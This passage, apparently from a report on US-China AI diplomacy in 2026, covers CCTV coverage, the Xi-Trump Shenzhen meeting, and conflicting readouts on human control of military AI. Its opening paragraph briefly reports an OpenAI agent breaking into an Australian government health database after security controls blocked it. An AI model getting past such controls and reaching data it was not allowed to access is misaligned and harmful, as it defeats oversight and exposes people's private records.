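Presenters on the same CCTV programme used two examples to explain the need for it to Chinese viewers. They said a US military system had mistaken a merchant ship's cargo for nuclear material, leading American forces to prepare to board the ship. They also described an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government health database after security controls had blocked it, which comes close to what safety researchers mean by loss of control. Both systems were American, and Chinese state media can discuss the danger more easily when the examples are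 foreign.

### November: Shenzhen and the question of military AI

Xi and Trump met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Xinhua's readout, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks (人工智能安全风险), and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This came at the end of his remarks, after Taiwan, trade, drugs and telephone fraud. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

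Bessent's account of the meeting the next day went well beyond this. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he ranked this among the main achievements of Trump's trip.

| Subject | Chinese account | US account |
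| --- | --- | --- |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Human control | AI must always remain under it | Humans must take part in military decisions |
| Military AI | Not mentioned in the Shenzhen readout | No major operation without a human involved |
| Name of the technology | "AI" in Xi's remarks, "super intelligence" in Trump's | White House: both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" |

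Bessent described the scope of the understanding in two different ways. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions", which would include a drone choosing a single target. He then said AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", which would allow it to do so in smaller ones. He also did not explain what counts as being involved, which could mean approving each strike or only switching a system on.

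The Chinese readout does not mention military AI, possibly because Xi agreed in conversation to something Beijing did not want to publish. Or Bessent may have heard the phrase about human control, which is general enough to include weapons, and applied it to the subject that interested him. The last row of the table gives a reason to be careful with American accounts. The White House announced in September that Xi had accepted Trump's new name for AI, but in November Xinhua still used the ordinary Chinese word for it in Xi's remarks and the new one only in Trump's.

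In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden called for human control only over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and affirmed more generally that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. But both governments confirmed that agreement, and in October 2026 CCTV still listed it among the achievements of the two countries' talks. The Shenzhen understanding would restrict far more if it took effect. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that nine days after the meeting neither side had explained how it would work.

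The rivalry over AI continued. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent called some Chinese models "dangerous" and said America's best defence was to keep its lead. Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for relations between their countries, but Xinhua did not list AI among the plan's contents. Their next meeting is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
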